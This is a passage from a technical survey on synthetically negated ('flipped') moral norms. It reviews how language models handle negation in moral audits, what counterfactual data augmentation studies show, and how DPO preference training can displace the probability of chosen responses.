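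### What human coders found

Elkins and Chun checked the agree/disagree measure by having two coders read 198 responses, including the reasoning each model gave after its answer. The coders sorted the responses into five classes: supports the action, opposes it, considers it permissible but not required, is uncertain, or refuses. The agree/disagree measure had counted 102 of the responses as endorsements, but the coders found that 39 of these (38%) were not. In 25 of those 39, the reasoning opposed the action.

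A model might disagree with "He should not rob the store" and then explain that robbery is wrong. The explanation takes account of the "not", but the one-word answer contradicts the explanation. The answer and the reasoning conflicted in this way in 13% of all coded responses and 32% of those from small open models. The required format probably contributed, because models had to give the answer before the reasoning and so couldn't use the reasoning to reach it.

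Averaged over the 16 models, the agree/disagree measure rises from about 28% for "should" to 42% for "should not". After correcting for this measure's errors with a coded sample weighted to match the full set, Elkins and Chun estimate that real endorsement was 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not". The sample is too small to show that endorsement fell, but it gives no sign of the large rise in the agree/disagree measure.

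Elkins and Chun also tested whether a language model could do the coding. GPT-4o mini matched the human label for 81% of the 198 responses. It scored about 0.88 on both support and opposition, where 1 is perfect, but 0 on the other three classes because it mislabeled all 24 responses that were permissible, uncertain or a refusal. Its average across the five classes was 0.351, below the passing score of 0.70 that Elkins and Chun had set. This average is harsh because it weights every class equally, and one class contained a single response. GPT-5 mini, a newer model, labeled every response as support or opposition.

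### A preference for "no"

A model can also contradict itself without misreading anything. A chatbot might answer "no" to "Should I report my colleague?" and "no" again to "Should I keep quiet about it?", neither of which contains "not". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models they tested leaned toward "no" in moral dilemmas, so rewording a question could reverse the advice. The models also favored inaction more strongly than people did. Comparisons of models with and without fine-tuning suggest that both biases come from training models to be chatbots.

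Cheung told 404 Media that the preference for "no" was surprising because people don't show it. The participants in these experiments didn't show it, but Rugg's questions about allowing and forbidding speeches suggest that survey respondents sometimes do.

Huang (2026) argues in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* that the bias doesn't reflect a change in moral judgment. Huang summarizes such effects with the formula P = σ((θ ± *m*)/*s*), where θ can be read as the model's leaning on the dilemma and *m* as the push from the wording, which can go either way. The S-shaped function σ converts the result to a probability, and *s* controls how sharply the answer depends on the leaning. With *m* = 1 and *s* = 1, changing the wording moves the probability from 27% to 73% if the model has no leaning (θ = 0), but only from 88% to 98% if it has a strong one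 (θ = 3).

This matters for flipped norms because most of them aren't dilemmas. Elkins and Chun chose scenarios with no obvious answer, where wording should have the most influence. A model that gives inconsistent answers about the desperate repairman may still judge "It is rude to protect the feelings of others" correctly. But the formula doesn't account for a model that misses the "not", which seems to happen *more* often with familiar facts.

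Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

### Three reasons to reject both sentences

A model that answers "disagree" to both "They should X" and "They should not X" may have ignored the "not", be biased toward the answer "disagree", or treat X as permissible but not required. All three make *p*₀ + *p*₁ − 1 negative, so that measure can't distinguish them, but two extra questions can. One uses an action that almost everyone thinks is required, such as calling an ambulance for an injured person. The other uses an optional action, such as lending a friend money, and replaces "should" with "may".

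| Explanation | "You should not call an ambulance" | "You may lend the money" and "You may refuse to lend it" |
|---|---|---|
| The model overlooks "not" | agree | no clear prediction |
| The model prefers "disagree" | disagree | disagree with both |
| The model thinks lending is optional | disagree | agree with both |

The results from Yoon and colleagues and from Zhou and colleagues are the clearest evidence that models overlook "not", since their tests didn't offer "agree" and "disagree" as answers. The moral audit is harder to interpret. The small open models' answers to individual dilemmas don't fit this explanation, although their overall rates do (they agreed with 24% of the "should" sentences and 23% of the "should not" sentences). They agreed 52% of the time that the repairman should rob the store and never agreed that he shouldn't. If they had overlooked the "not", both figures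 would have been 52%. US commercial models agreed with the same two sentences 40% and 2% of the time. Both groups clearly reacted to the "not", but by rejecting the prohibition.

In another dilemma, a soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably contains both terrorists and civilians. The small open models had an apparent endorsement rate of 100% for both short sentences, and Elkins and Chun conclude that the models ignored the negation. By their definition of the rate, though, the models were consistent, always agreeing that the soldier should fire and always disagreeing that he shouldn't. A model that ignored the "not" would have agreed with both sentences, so its endorsement rate would have been 100% for the first and 0% for the second.

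A preference for "disagree" therefore explains the robbery results better than misreading does, though two dilemmas are too few to show whether this holds for all 14. Agreement bias, where a model agrees with any statement, doesn't fit the results for either dilemma. It could have contributed to the Chinese models' +0.16, since they agreed with slightly too many sentences overall.

The permissible-but-not-required explanation seems to have played almost no part in the audit, where coders found only one such response in 198. The same can't be assumed for everyday norms, because many of the actions in a dataset like Delphi's, such as turning down a trip, are optional, and a model is right to reject both "you should" and "you should not" about them.

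### Using models to write, label and filter flipped examples

A language model that writes flipped examples may put the "not" in the wrong clause. Synthetic negation leaves the action unchanged, so a program can easily catch this error by comparing the action in the original and flipped sentences and rejecting any pair in which it differs. For short norms with a familiar evaluative word, replacing that word with its opposite from a list avoids the problem.

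Labeling is riskier because a builder who asks a model to mark each sentence "agree" or "disagree" will use only the one-word answer, the part of the response that Elkins and Chun found unreliable. The label will be wrong even if the model would have explained the sentence correctly. If the model overlooks "not" in 10% of flipped sentences and labels all the originals correctly, only 5% of the labels are wrong, but every error trains a model to ignore "not".

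Synthetic negation already supplies a label, so a builder is more likely to use a model as a filter, removing examples where the model's label differs from the automatic one. This can remove good examples along with bad ones. If a dataset has 1,000 original sentences and 1,000 flipped ones, a filter that mislabels 10% of the flipped ones would remove 100 sentences containing "not", leaving 1,000 "agree" labels and 900 "disagree" labels. Always answering "agree" would then score 52.6%.

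Asking about both members of each pair is a better check. If the model gives the same answer to both, a person should review the pair. The model may be right that the action is optional, and discarding these pairs would remove optional actions from the dataset. Elkins and Chun recommend, but haven't tested, a similar check for models that give advice. Builders can also offer "neither required nor forbidden" as an answer, but they should first try it on actions known to be optional, because the AI judges in the audit had that option and didn't use it correctly.

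Changing the prompt should help too, and letting the model reason before it answers is probably the most useful change, given the results for Grok and Qwen. Varying the order and names of the options can reveal a preference for one of them. A labeling prompt should also include some negated sentences as examples. In tests by Kim and colleagues, repeated answers on multiple-choice and yes/no questions were 9 to 11 points more common when the worked examples were all ordinary questions than when they were all negated. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana improved overall accuracy by up to 3.2% with prompts designed for negation, including explicit warnings.

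Builders can avoid "not" by replacing a word with its opposite, such as "kind" with "rude". A model should be less likely to overlook this change because it alters the most important word in the sentence. However, Zhou and colleagues studied only explicit markers such as "not", and Yoon and colleagues inserted only words of that type, so neither study tested this. The swap also produces a contrary, meaning that both statements can be false, so builders can safely use it only for norms that people accept.

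## Whether training on flipped examples generalises

Training on flipped examples is worthwhile only if it helps a model with sentences that were not made by flipping. Kiehne and colleagues showed that models can learn reversed norms, but their test norms came from the same program as their training norms. Most of the other evidence comes from counterfactual augmentation in tasks like rating film reviews and detecting hate speech. In those tasks, edited examples often help small models, but the gains tend to shrink or disappear when the edits are all of one kind or when compared with the gains from adding an equal amount of ordinary data.

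### Film reviews that people rewrote

Kaushik and colleagues paired about 2,400 film reviews with versions that workers had rewritten to reverse the rating. They trained five kinds of model, three of which appear in the table. The SVM only counts words, the Bi-LSTM is a small neural network that reads them in order, and BERT had already been trained on a large amount of text. Each cell gives accuracy on original reviews, then accuracy on rewritten ones.

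| Training data | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% / 51.0% | 79.3% / 55.7% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% / 54.3% | 80.4% / 59.6% | 90.2% / 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their rewrites | 83.7% / 87.3% | 81.5% / 92.0% | 88.5% / 95.1% |

The SVM trained on originals did little better than guessing on the rewritten reviews. It had learned, for example, that "horror" signals a bad review and "romantic" a good one. Workers who turned a negative review of a horror film into a positive one had no reason to remove the word "horror", so the word appeared with both ratings in the combined data and no longer predicted either.

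A high score on rewritten reviews could also mean that a model had learned the workers' writing style. BERT distinguished originals from rewrites 77.3% of the time, so their edits were often detectable. Tests on unedited text are better evidence. On Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, models trained on the combined data did better than models trained on the same number of original reviews in 14 of 15 comparisons, and BERT gained 3.6 to 5.1 points.

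Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit sentence pairs from SNLI, the dataset for deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. A Bi-LSTM given only the hypotheses scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, but 44.0% after training on the same number of original and edited pairs. Always choosing the most common label scores 34.7%, so the edits had removed much of the artefact. The edits lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%, but raised it on pairs with edited premises from 44.6% to 64.6%.

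### The same amount of ordinary data

The inference tests used only SNLI sentences, original or edited. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) used MultiNLI, whose premises come from ten sources of text, to test models trained on the same data. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on 8,300 ordinary pairs, and on only the 1,700 originals that workers had edited.

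Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy on MultiNLI, but training on 8,300 ordinary pairs worked just as well. One reason may be that edited examples repeat most of their source text. The edited dataset contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary one.

Adding more than 6,000 edited examples to the 1,700 originals made the model less robust on one test of negation. The test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which inserts a "not" without changing the correct answer.

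Comparing equal amounts of data makes sense if an edited example costs as much as a new one, as Huang and colleagues assume for crowd workers. Flipped norms cost almost nothing to produce, so a dataset builder mainly needs to know whether adding them to an existing dataset helps. Adding edits did help on MultiNLI in this experiment, but people wrote those edits, which were far more varied than a flipping program's would be.

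### How an edit can hide a valid feature

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain these mixed results with an example about a woman whose two children are eating pizza. The hypothesis "the two children near the lady are eating something" is true. A worker can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every worker changes the verb, a model can learn to rely on verbs and ignore numbers, although both matter.

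Their mathematical version reduces to three numerical features and a label *y* that is +1 or −1 equally often. Each feature equals *y* times its strength, plus random noise with variance 1.

- *e* is a valid feature that editors change, with strength *m*ₑ.
- *u* is a valid feature that editors leave alone, with strength *m*ᵤ.
- *s* is a spurious feature with strength *m*ₛ. It goes with the label in training but not in later use.

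The model is a weighted sum of the features, fitted by least squares.

1. **Training on the originals.** Each feature gets a weight equal to its strength divided by 1 + *m*ₑ² + *m*ᵤ² + *m*ₛ². The model has no way to tell *s* from the valid features, so it relies on all three.
2. **Adding an edited copy of each example.** The label changes sign, and the editor changes *e* to match. The copy keeps the old values of *u* and *s*, which now point to the wrong label.
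3. **Training on both.** Across each pair, *u* agrees with the label once and disagrees once, so its correlation with the label is zero. The same is true of *s*. Both get a weight of zero, and *e* gets *m*ₑ / (1 + *m*ₑ²).

The edits removed the spurious feature, as intended, but also a valid one. Whether this improves the model depends on how much of the valid signal the editors changed. Suppose the valid features have a combined squared strength of 1, the spurious feature also has a squared strength of 1, and *a* is the edited share of the valid signal, so *m*ₑ² = *a* and *m*ᵤ² = 1 − *a*. The ideal model uses both valid features and ignores *s*. When *s* is unrelated to the label, the mean squared difference from the ideal model's predictions is 1/6 without edits and (1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*)) with them.

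| Edited share of the valid signal | Error without edits | Error with edits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 25% | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 75% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0 |

Edits therefore help only if they cover more than half of the valid signal. Joshi and He put the threshold at about 77%, but their proof omits the covariance between the edited and unedited features, and including it lowers the threshold to 50%.

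Fan, Chen and colleagues call this problem myopia in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023). They analyze it with a different classifier, measuring the angle between its weights and the ideal ones. With the strengths used here, the cosine of that angle is 1/√2 without edits and √*a* with them, so the threshold for *a* is again one half. They suggest that editing works better for reviews than for inference because a review has fewer valid features, so an editor is likely to change most of them.

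### What happened with real edits

To test the idea on real text, Joshi and He sorted human edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. In the experiment closest to synthetic negation, they used BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and replaced 683 of its 9,427 training examples with ones in which a worker had changed a negation.

| Type of edit in the test | Ordinary training data | With negation edits |
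|---|---|---|
| Negation changed | 62.6% | 72.9% |
| Words inserted | 57.1% | 65.4% |
| Number or quantity changed | 61.0% | 61.8% |
| Word replaced | 65.8% | 63.2% |
| Phrase replaced | 69.0% | 66.7% |

The model got much better at the type of edit it was trained on and slightly worse at replaced words and phrases, though those losses are close to the variation between training runs. The effect was stronger on SNLI, where half of the 1,400 training examples were edits. Training on inserted words lowered accuracy on negation from 69.3% to 55.0%, although that test had only 80 items. When Joshi and He used 7,000 examples, only a tenth of them edits, the losses mostly disappeared. This suggests that flipped examples are safer as a small part of a varied dataset than as half of a narrow one.

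Accuracy on MultiNLI also rose as the researchers included more types of edit, with the total fixed at 1,400 examples. But RoBERTa, which had learned from more text than BERT, scored lower on MultiNLI after training on the edited data (70.0%) than after training on ordinary SNLI (73.8%). BERT scored about the same with both (60.2% and 59.7%). Models that have already learned many valid features may gain less from edits and lose more.

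Edits can also strengthen a spurious correlation. In SNLI, words like "not" were already associated with the contradiction label, and the edited pairs made that association stronger. Joshi and He tested models on items that contain a negation but aren't contradictions. Training on the edited data lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7% on such items from MultiNLI, and from 57.5% to 49.6% on the "false is not true" test.

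A flipping program can produce a far stronger link between "not" and the label "disagree". Suppose 50 of 1,000 accepted norms contain "not", and the program makes a flipped copy of every norm by removing "not" from those 50 and inserting it in the other 950. Across the originals and the copies, 1,000 sentences contain "not", and 95% of them have the label "disagree".

### A dataset in which only the verdict changes

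The two statements in a flipped moral pair describe the same action and differ only in the evaluative word. Because each action appears with both labels, the toy model predicts that a weighted sum will give the action no weight and learn nothing about conduct.

This is too pessimistic for a language model, which can combine features instead of just adding them, as the pre-trained models that Kiehne and colleagues used did. With praise and "agree" scored as +1 and their opposites as −1, the verdict times the label gives the value that people place on the action:

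| Statement | Verdict | Label | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is rude to run a blender at 5am. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| It is kind to run a blender at 5am. | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Both rows give the same value for running a blender at 5am, so flipping the norm doesn't change what the dataset records about it.

The same calculation shows that flipping preserves spurious correlations between a detail and the value of the action. Suppose that 100 norms mention 5am and 90 of them condemn something, usually for being noisy. Flipping gives 200 statements, and the value of the action is −1 in 180 of them. A model could still treat 5am as a sign of bad behavior and condemn someone for reading quietly at that hour. Flipping can't weaken this link because both statements in a pair contain it. Changing "It's rude to run a blender at 5am" to the false statement "It's rude to read a book at 5am" would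 weaken it.

### Swapping sentiment words for antonyms

The closest automatic relative of synthetic negation replaces the opinion words in a review with antonyms and reverses the rating, an idea also known as dual sentiment analysis. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, first have to find the words that carry the opinion. Their program does this in four steps:

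1. It trains a simple classifier and lists the words that most affect its predictions.
2. For each word, it looks for two sentences with opposite ratings that are nearly identical apart from one such word, like "It was a boring read" and "The book was great and long".
3. It keeps the word if the rest of the two sentences match closely enough.
4. It replaces every word it has kept with a dictionary antonym and reverses the rating.

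The second step is meant to separate "boring", which makes a review negative, from "free", which merely appears in many negative reviews of free e-books. On film reviews, 27 of the 32 words the program chose were right. The table shows how a word-counting classifier performed on Kaushik and colleagues' reviews.

| Added to the original training reviews | Original tests | Human-edited tests |
|---|---|---|
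| Nothing | 81.6% | 61.5% |
| Antonym swaps, words chosen by the program | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Antonym swaps, 282 words chosen by people | 77.3% | 85.7% |
| Human rewrites | 81.8% | 86.9% |

With a good word list, training on antonym swaps came within 1.2 points of training on human rewrites on the edited tests. A list of about 100 words gave most of the benefit, and writing one would take far less time than having workers rewrite 1,700 reviews. But training on the swaps lowered accuracy on original reviews by more than four points, while training on human rewrites didn't lower it.

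The edited tests also favor this method, because many of the human edits replaced opinion words too. Fan and colleagues used reviews from three other sources, which nobody had edited, and averaged the results:

| Training data | Bi-LSTM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 62.8% | 85.4% | 90.3% |
| Originals and antonym swaps | 61.9% | 86.8% | 83.8% |
| Originals and human rewrites | 70.6% | 88.4% | 91.6% |

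Antonym swaps improved BERT's score slightly but lowered RoBERTa's by 6.5 points, while human rewrites improved the scores of all three models. As the "horror" example shows, both methods break the link between a film's genre and its rating, so the difference in results probably comes from the variety of the edits. People also added sarcasm, changed star ratings, and turned facts into hopes, for example by writing that a world was "supposed to be" fantastic.

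Fan and colleagues found that models trained on edited reviews rely too much on single words and too little on sentence structure. For example, one review called a film predictable but went on to praise its style. A model trained on edited reviews narrowly rated it negative, while a model trained on the originals rated it positive with 99% confidence.

Fan and colleagues reduced the problem by adding two penalties to the training method. One favors features that work equally well on original and edited reviews, and the other keeps the model's representations of a pair alike except in the part that determines the rating. The penalties raised RoBERTa's score with antonym swaps to 88.8%, still below the 90.3% it scored with no edited data.

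Film reviews should be an easy case for antonym swaps, because the rating largely reflects the opinion words. If swaps can hurt a model there, dataset builders shouldn't assume they are harmless in moral data. The evaluative word is easier to find in moral norms, though, because workers on *Social Chemistry 101* had already separated it from the action.

### Sexism and hate speech

Detecting abusive language is closer to moral judgment, because the label depends on what a sentence expresses about people. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on posts that people had edited to change whether they were sexist or hateful. They kept the training set the same size by replacing some of the originals with edits. On data from other sources, the F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.66 for sexism and from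 0.63 to 0.66 for hate speech. On new posts from the original sources, it fell from 0.84 to 0.81 for sexism and from 0.98 to 0.93 for hate speech.

Sen and colleagues then compared types of edit. Some directly altered the sexism or hate the model had to detect, by changing a gender word or an identity term. Others were more general, such as adding a negation or a hedge. Direct edits worked best for sexism, while a mixture of the two types worked best for hate speech. Models trained only on the general edits had mixed results.

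One of their examples changes "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport". This edit is closer to changing the facts, because it replaces the subject and keeps the verdict "should not". Synthetic negation would have produced "Females should commentate on sport", the type of edit that helped less reliably.

A year later, the same group found that training on the direct edits increased false alarms. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) tested models on posts that mention gender or identity, many of them harmless. With edited training data, the sexism model missed fewer sexist posts (33%, down from 64%) but wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones (37%, up from 16%). For hate speech, false alarms rose from 36% to 43%. If workers usually make a post harmless by removing the word "women", a model can learn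 to treat the word itself as a sign of sexism.

The one exception was on HateCheck, a set of test sentences written to expose errors, where false alarms for hate speech fell from 24% to 8%. More than half of the hate speech edits had changed emotional words, which may have taught the model that a sentence like "I absolutely adore Muslims" is harmless. Combining direct and general edits also reduced false alarms for hate speech without lowering the F1 score.

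A moral classifier trained mostly on swaps between "kind" and "rude" might classify any sentence containing "rude" as negative, including "It is kind to forgive a rude guest". Builders can test for this with sentences in which an evaluative word describes someone other than the person being judged.

In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human edits with edits by ChatGPT, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice, which is based on GPT-2. They gave every automatic edit the opposite label without checking it, as synthetic negation does. Human edits were the most useful for hate speech, with ChatGPT's fairly close behind, and a mixture of human and automatic edits was best for sexism.

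Wrong labels explain much of the difference. Two of the researchers read 600 automatic edits and found that 57% of those for sexism and 70% of those for hate speech hadn't changed the label. ChatGPT did better but failed 14% of the time for sexism and 42% for hate speech. In one failure, Flan-T5 simply swapped in an antonym, changing "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which reverses the claim but is still a sexist generalization.

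Sen and colleagues used models that are now several years old. Newer pipelines that check and revise their edits, such as *iFlip*, should fail less often. But a more capable model that only had to reverse the claim could still write the sentence in the risk-taking example, because reversing what a sentence asserts doesn't always reverse the property that a dataset labels. Flipped norms mostly avoid this problem because their label records whether people accept the assertion itself.

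### Two million negated statements

Wang, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Commonsense Knowledge with Negation*, offer the most recent evidence that automatic negation can help. They started from ATOMIC, the collection of everyday events, and from the negated events that Jiang and colleagues had added to it. Each entry becomes a statement such as "if the person is hungry, then the person wants to eat food". A language model inserted "not" in the "if" part, the "then" part or both, which produced a collection of more than two million statements. People judged 7,200 of them:

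| Statement | Valid | Invalid | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 2.3% | 26.2% |
| "Not" in the "if" part | 6.3% | 45.7% | 48.0% |
| "Not" in the "then" part | 6.5% | 65.8% | 27.7% |
| "Not" in both parts | 45.1% | 5.6% | 49.3% |

Negating the "then" part of a statement, which is roughly like negating a verdict, rarely left a valid statement and added almost no ambiguity beyond what the originals already had. Negating the "if" part, which is roughly like negating an action, made nearly half of the statements ambiguous. This supports the decision to flip verdicts and leave actions alone, although the statements were everyday predictions rather than moral norms.

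A model labeled the rest of the collection. On the statements that people had judged, its "valid" labels were correct 70% of the time and its "invalid" labels 79% of the time. Training on these imperfect labels still helped. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B before training, after training on the older collections, and after training on the new one. In the retrieval test, the model has to match two queries to two documents that differ mainly in a negation, and guessing scores 25%.

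| Test | Before | Older collections | New collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA (reading) | 68.7% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| RTE with negation (inference) | 60.0% | 65.3% | 81.3% |
| MultiNLI with negation (inference) | 47.0% | 51.1% | 63.9% |
| NevIR (retrieval) | 30.6% | 37.9% | 42.2% |

Qwen2 7B also improved on all four tests, by 5 to 11 points. These gains are slightly overstated because Wang and colleagues report the best of three training mixtures for each test. On CondaQA, the share of questions that Llama answered correctly for all four versions of a passage rose only from 31.5% to 33.5%. Still, the tests differ a lot from the training statements, so the models had learned something general about negation. Training on random labels made performance much worse, which shows that the models learned from the labels, not just from seeing more sentences with "not".

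The choice of training examples may also have mattered. Wang and colleagues selected groups from ATOMIC in which negating one part of a statement changed its validity and negating the other part didn't. A model therefore couldn't succeed by reversing its answer whenever a statement contained "not". Flipped norms don't prevent this shortcut, because every flip reverses the label. A dataset builder could prevent it by adding statements in which "not" doesn't change the label, such as "It is kind to visit a friend who is not ill".

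### Teaching a fact without its negation

When training teaches a model an answer but not when to withhold it, the model can give that answer even where negation makes it wrong. This has happened in model editing, which changes a small part of a language model's parameters to replace one fact with another. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of changing a model's answer about the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it also completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

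All nine editing methods that Liu and colleagues tested failed on such negated queries, on all four datasets. Using the negated sentence to make the edit changed little. After an edit with "is not English", the model still tended to answer "English" to both queries. This is probably because these methods adjust the model's internal representation of the name until the model produces the target word. Nothing in that process rewards the model for taking account of "is" or "is not".

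Some of the failure may not come from editing, since ordinary models often repeat their answer when a question is negated. But the result shows how a standard test can miss the problem. A test that contains only positive queries can't distinguish a model that knows a fact from one that has only linked a name to a word. A moral dataset that contains only accepted norms has the same weakness.

### Learning "not" and learning what is wrong

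The gains on negation tests don't show that a model has become better at judging conduct. CondaQA supplies a passage and the inference tests supply a premise, so the model has the relevant facts and only needs to work out the effect of "not". That skill can transfer between subjects because "not" works in much the same way in sentences about cooking and cruelty. The gains from Yoon and colleagues' training method probably carried over to new benchmarks for the same reason.

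Moral distinctions transfer less easily than negation does. A model that handles "not" perfectly still has to learn from another source that running a blender at 5am is acceptable if the neighbors are away.

The work on Delphi does not compare models trained with and without flipped examples. Such a comparison could separate these skills by using two sets of human-written test statements. One set would reverse the verdict and keep the action ("It is considerate to run a blender at 5am"), and the other would keep the verdict and change the facts ("It is rude to run a blender at 5am in an empty house"). If the analysis of flipped pairs is right, training on flipped examples should improve scores on the first set and do little for the second. If scores on the second set fall, the model is probably relying too much on the evaluative word, and builders should use fewer flipped examples or add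 examples in which the facts change.

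## Flipped pairs in preference training

In preference training, the flipped example always becomes the rejected response, so nobody has to rank the two responses. If the prompt is "Is it kind to protect the feelings of others?" and the chosen answer begins "Yes, it is kind", a program reverses the verdict to make a rejected answer that begins "No, it is rude".

Each of Delphi's statements had its own label, but a preference pair contains only a comparison. The model therefore learns that one response is better than the other, but not whether either is good. This has some surprising effects for flipped pairs, which share most of their words.

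### The DPO loss

Some developers use preference pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. For each pair, it minimizes this loss:

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

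- *x* is the prompt, *y*⁺ the chosen response and *y*⁻ the rejected one.
- π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to response *y*.
- π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability from the reference model, usually a copy of the model from before preference training.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly a given change in the probabilities affects the loss.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

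The part in square brackets is the margin, which measures how much the chosen response's probability has grown relative to the rejected one's since training began. The loss falls whenever the margin grows. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out, the loss does not directly constrain the probability of either response.

The following example uses natural logarithms and β = 0.1:

| | Before training | After training |
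|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen response | −10 | −12 |
| Log-probability of the rejected response | −10 | −16 |
| Margin | 0 | 4 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The loss has improved, but the chosen response is now about seven times less likely (e² ≈ 7.4). The rejected response is about 400 times less likely. Other responses must have gained the probability that these two lost, and the loss doesn't depend on which responses gained it. If the chosen response had risen to −8 and the rejected one had fallen to −12, the margin would also be 4 and the loss would be the same.

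Training still pushes strongly to widen the margin at this point, because the size of each DPO update is proportional to σ(−β × margin), which has only fallen from 0.50 to 0.40.

### Pairs that differ by a few words

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of chosen responses during preference training. According to the paper, Pal and colleagues had suggested earlier that year that pairs with a small edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) cause this fall. A flipped pair can differ by a single word. Pal and colleagues proposed a modified loss, DPOP, with an extra term to counter the fall.

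A language model produces a response one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and the log-probability of the response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. This makes it possible to see what DPO does with the responses "It is kind to protect feelings" and "It is rude to protect feelings":

1. **"It is"** has the same probability in both responses, so it cancels out of the margin.
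2. **"Kind" and "rude"** provide the contrast that the builder wants the model to learn.
3. **"To protect feelings"** follows a different verdict in each response, so it doesn't cancel. The margin grows if these words become less likely after "rude" than after "kind".

The third part has little to do with morality. The two contexts differ by one word, so training that makes "to protect feelings" less likely after "rude" will probably make it less likely after "kind" too. A dataset builder can avoid this by putting the verdict last, as in "Protecting feelings is kind" and "Protecting feelings is rude", so that the identical words before it cancel.

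### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can happen even when each response is a single token. Their prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. They first trained three small models to give the preferred answer, then trained each with DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

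| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
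| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

The "other forms" differ only in capitalization or a leading space, so the displacement in the first three rows is harmless, and Razin and colleagues call it benign. In the last three rows, some of the probability went to answers with a different or opposite meaning, which they call catastrophic displacement.

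Their explanation is geometric. A model represents its current state as a list of numbers, and it represents each token as another list. The better a token's list matches the state, the more likely the token. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the state in the direction of "No" minus "Never". As a simplified illustration, suppose each list has just one number: −2 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". A token's score is its number times the state, and the state moves by 1 − 2 = −1. The score of "No" then changes by −1, that of "Never" by −2 and that of "Yes" by +2. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained even more. (Training also changes the tokens' own numbers, which this illustration ignores.)

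If the pair is "Yes" over "No" instead, the state moves by −3, and "Yes" and its close variants gain. Flipped pairs normally look like this because their verdicts are opposites. Pairs are dangerous when both responses share a stance. A builder could create such a pair by weakening a verdict instead of reversing it, as in preferring "It's wrong" over "It's terrible".

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found no displacement after a single training step on a single pair. The chosen response and a response similar in meaning both became more likely, and the rejected one became less likely. When they trained on many pairs in one step, many chosen responses became less likely, which they attribute partly to similarities in meaning between responses. The single-pair finding doesn't contradict the "No" and "Never"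 result, because Razin and colleagues recorded the largest fall over a whole training run, not the effect of one step.

### Similarity as the model represents it

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. A hidden embedding is the list of numbers that represents the model's state just before it produces a token. Let H⁺ be the sum of these embeddings over the chosen response and H⁻ the sum over the rejected one. Then

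CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

where the first term measures how far the two sums point in the same direction and the second subtracts the squared size of H⁺. A higher score means that the model represents the responses as more similar.

To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, from least to most similar, and trained models on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the ranking matched the amount of displacement exactly. The chosen responses became more likely after training on the lowest-scoring pairs and much less likely after training on the highest-scoring ones.

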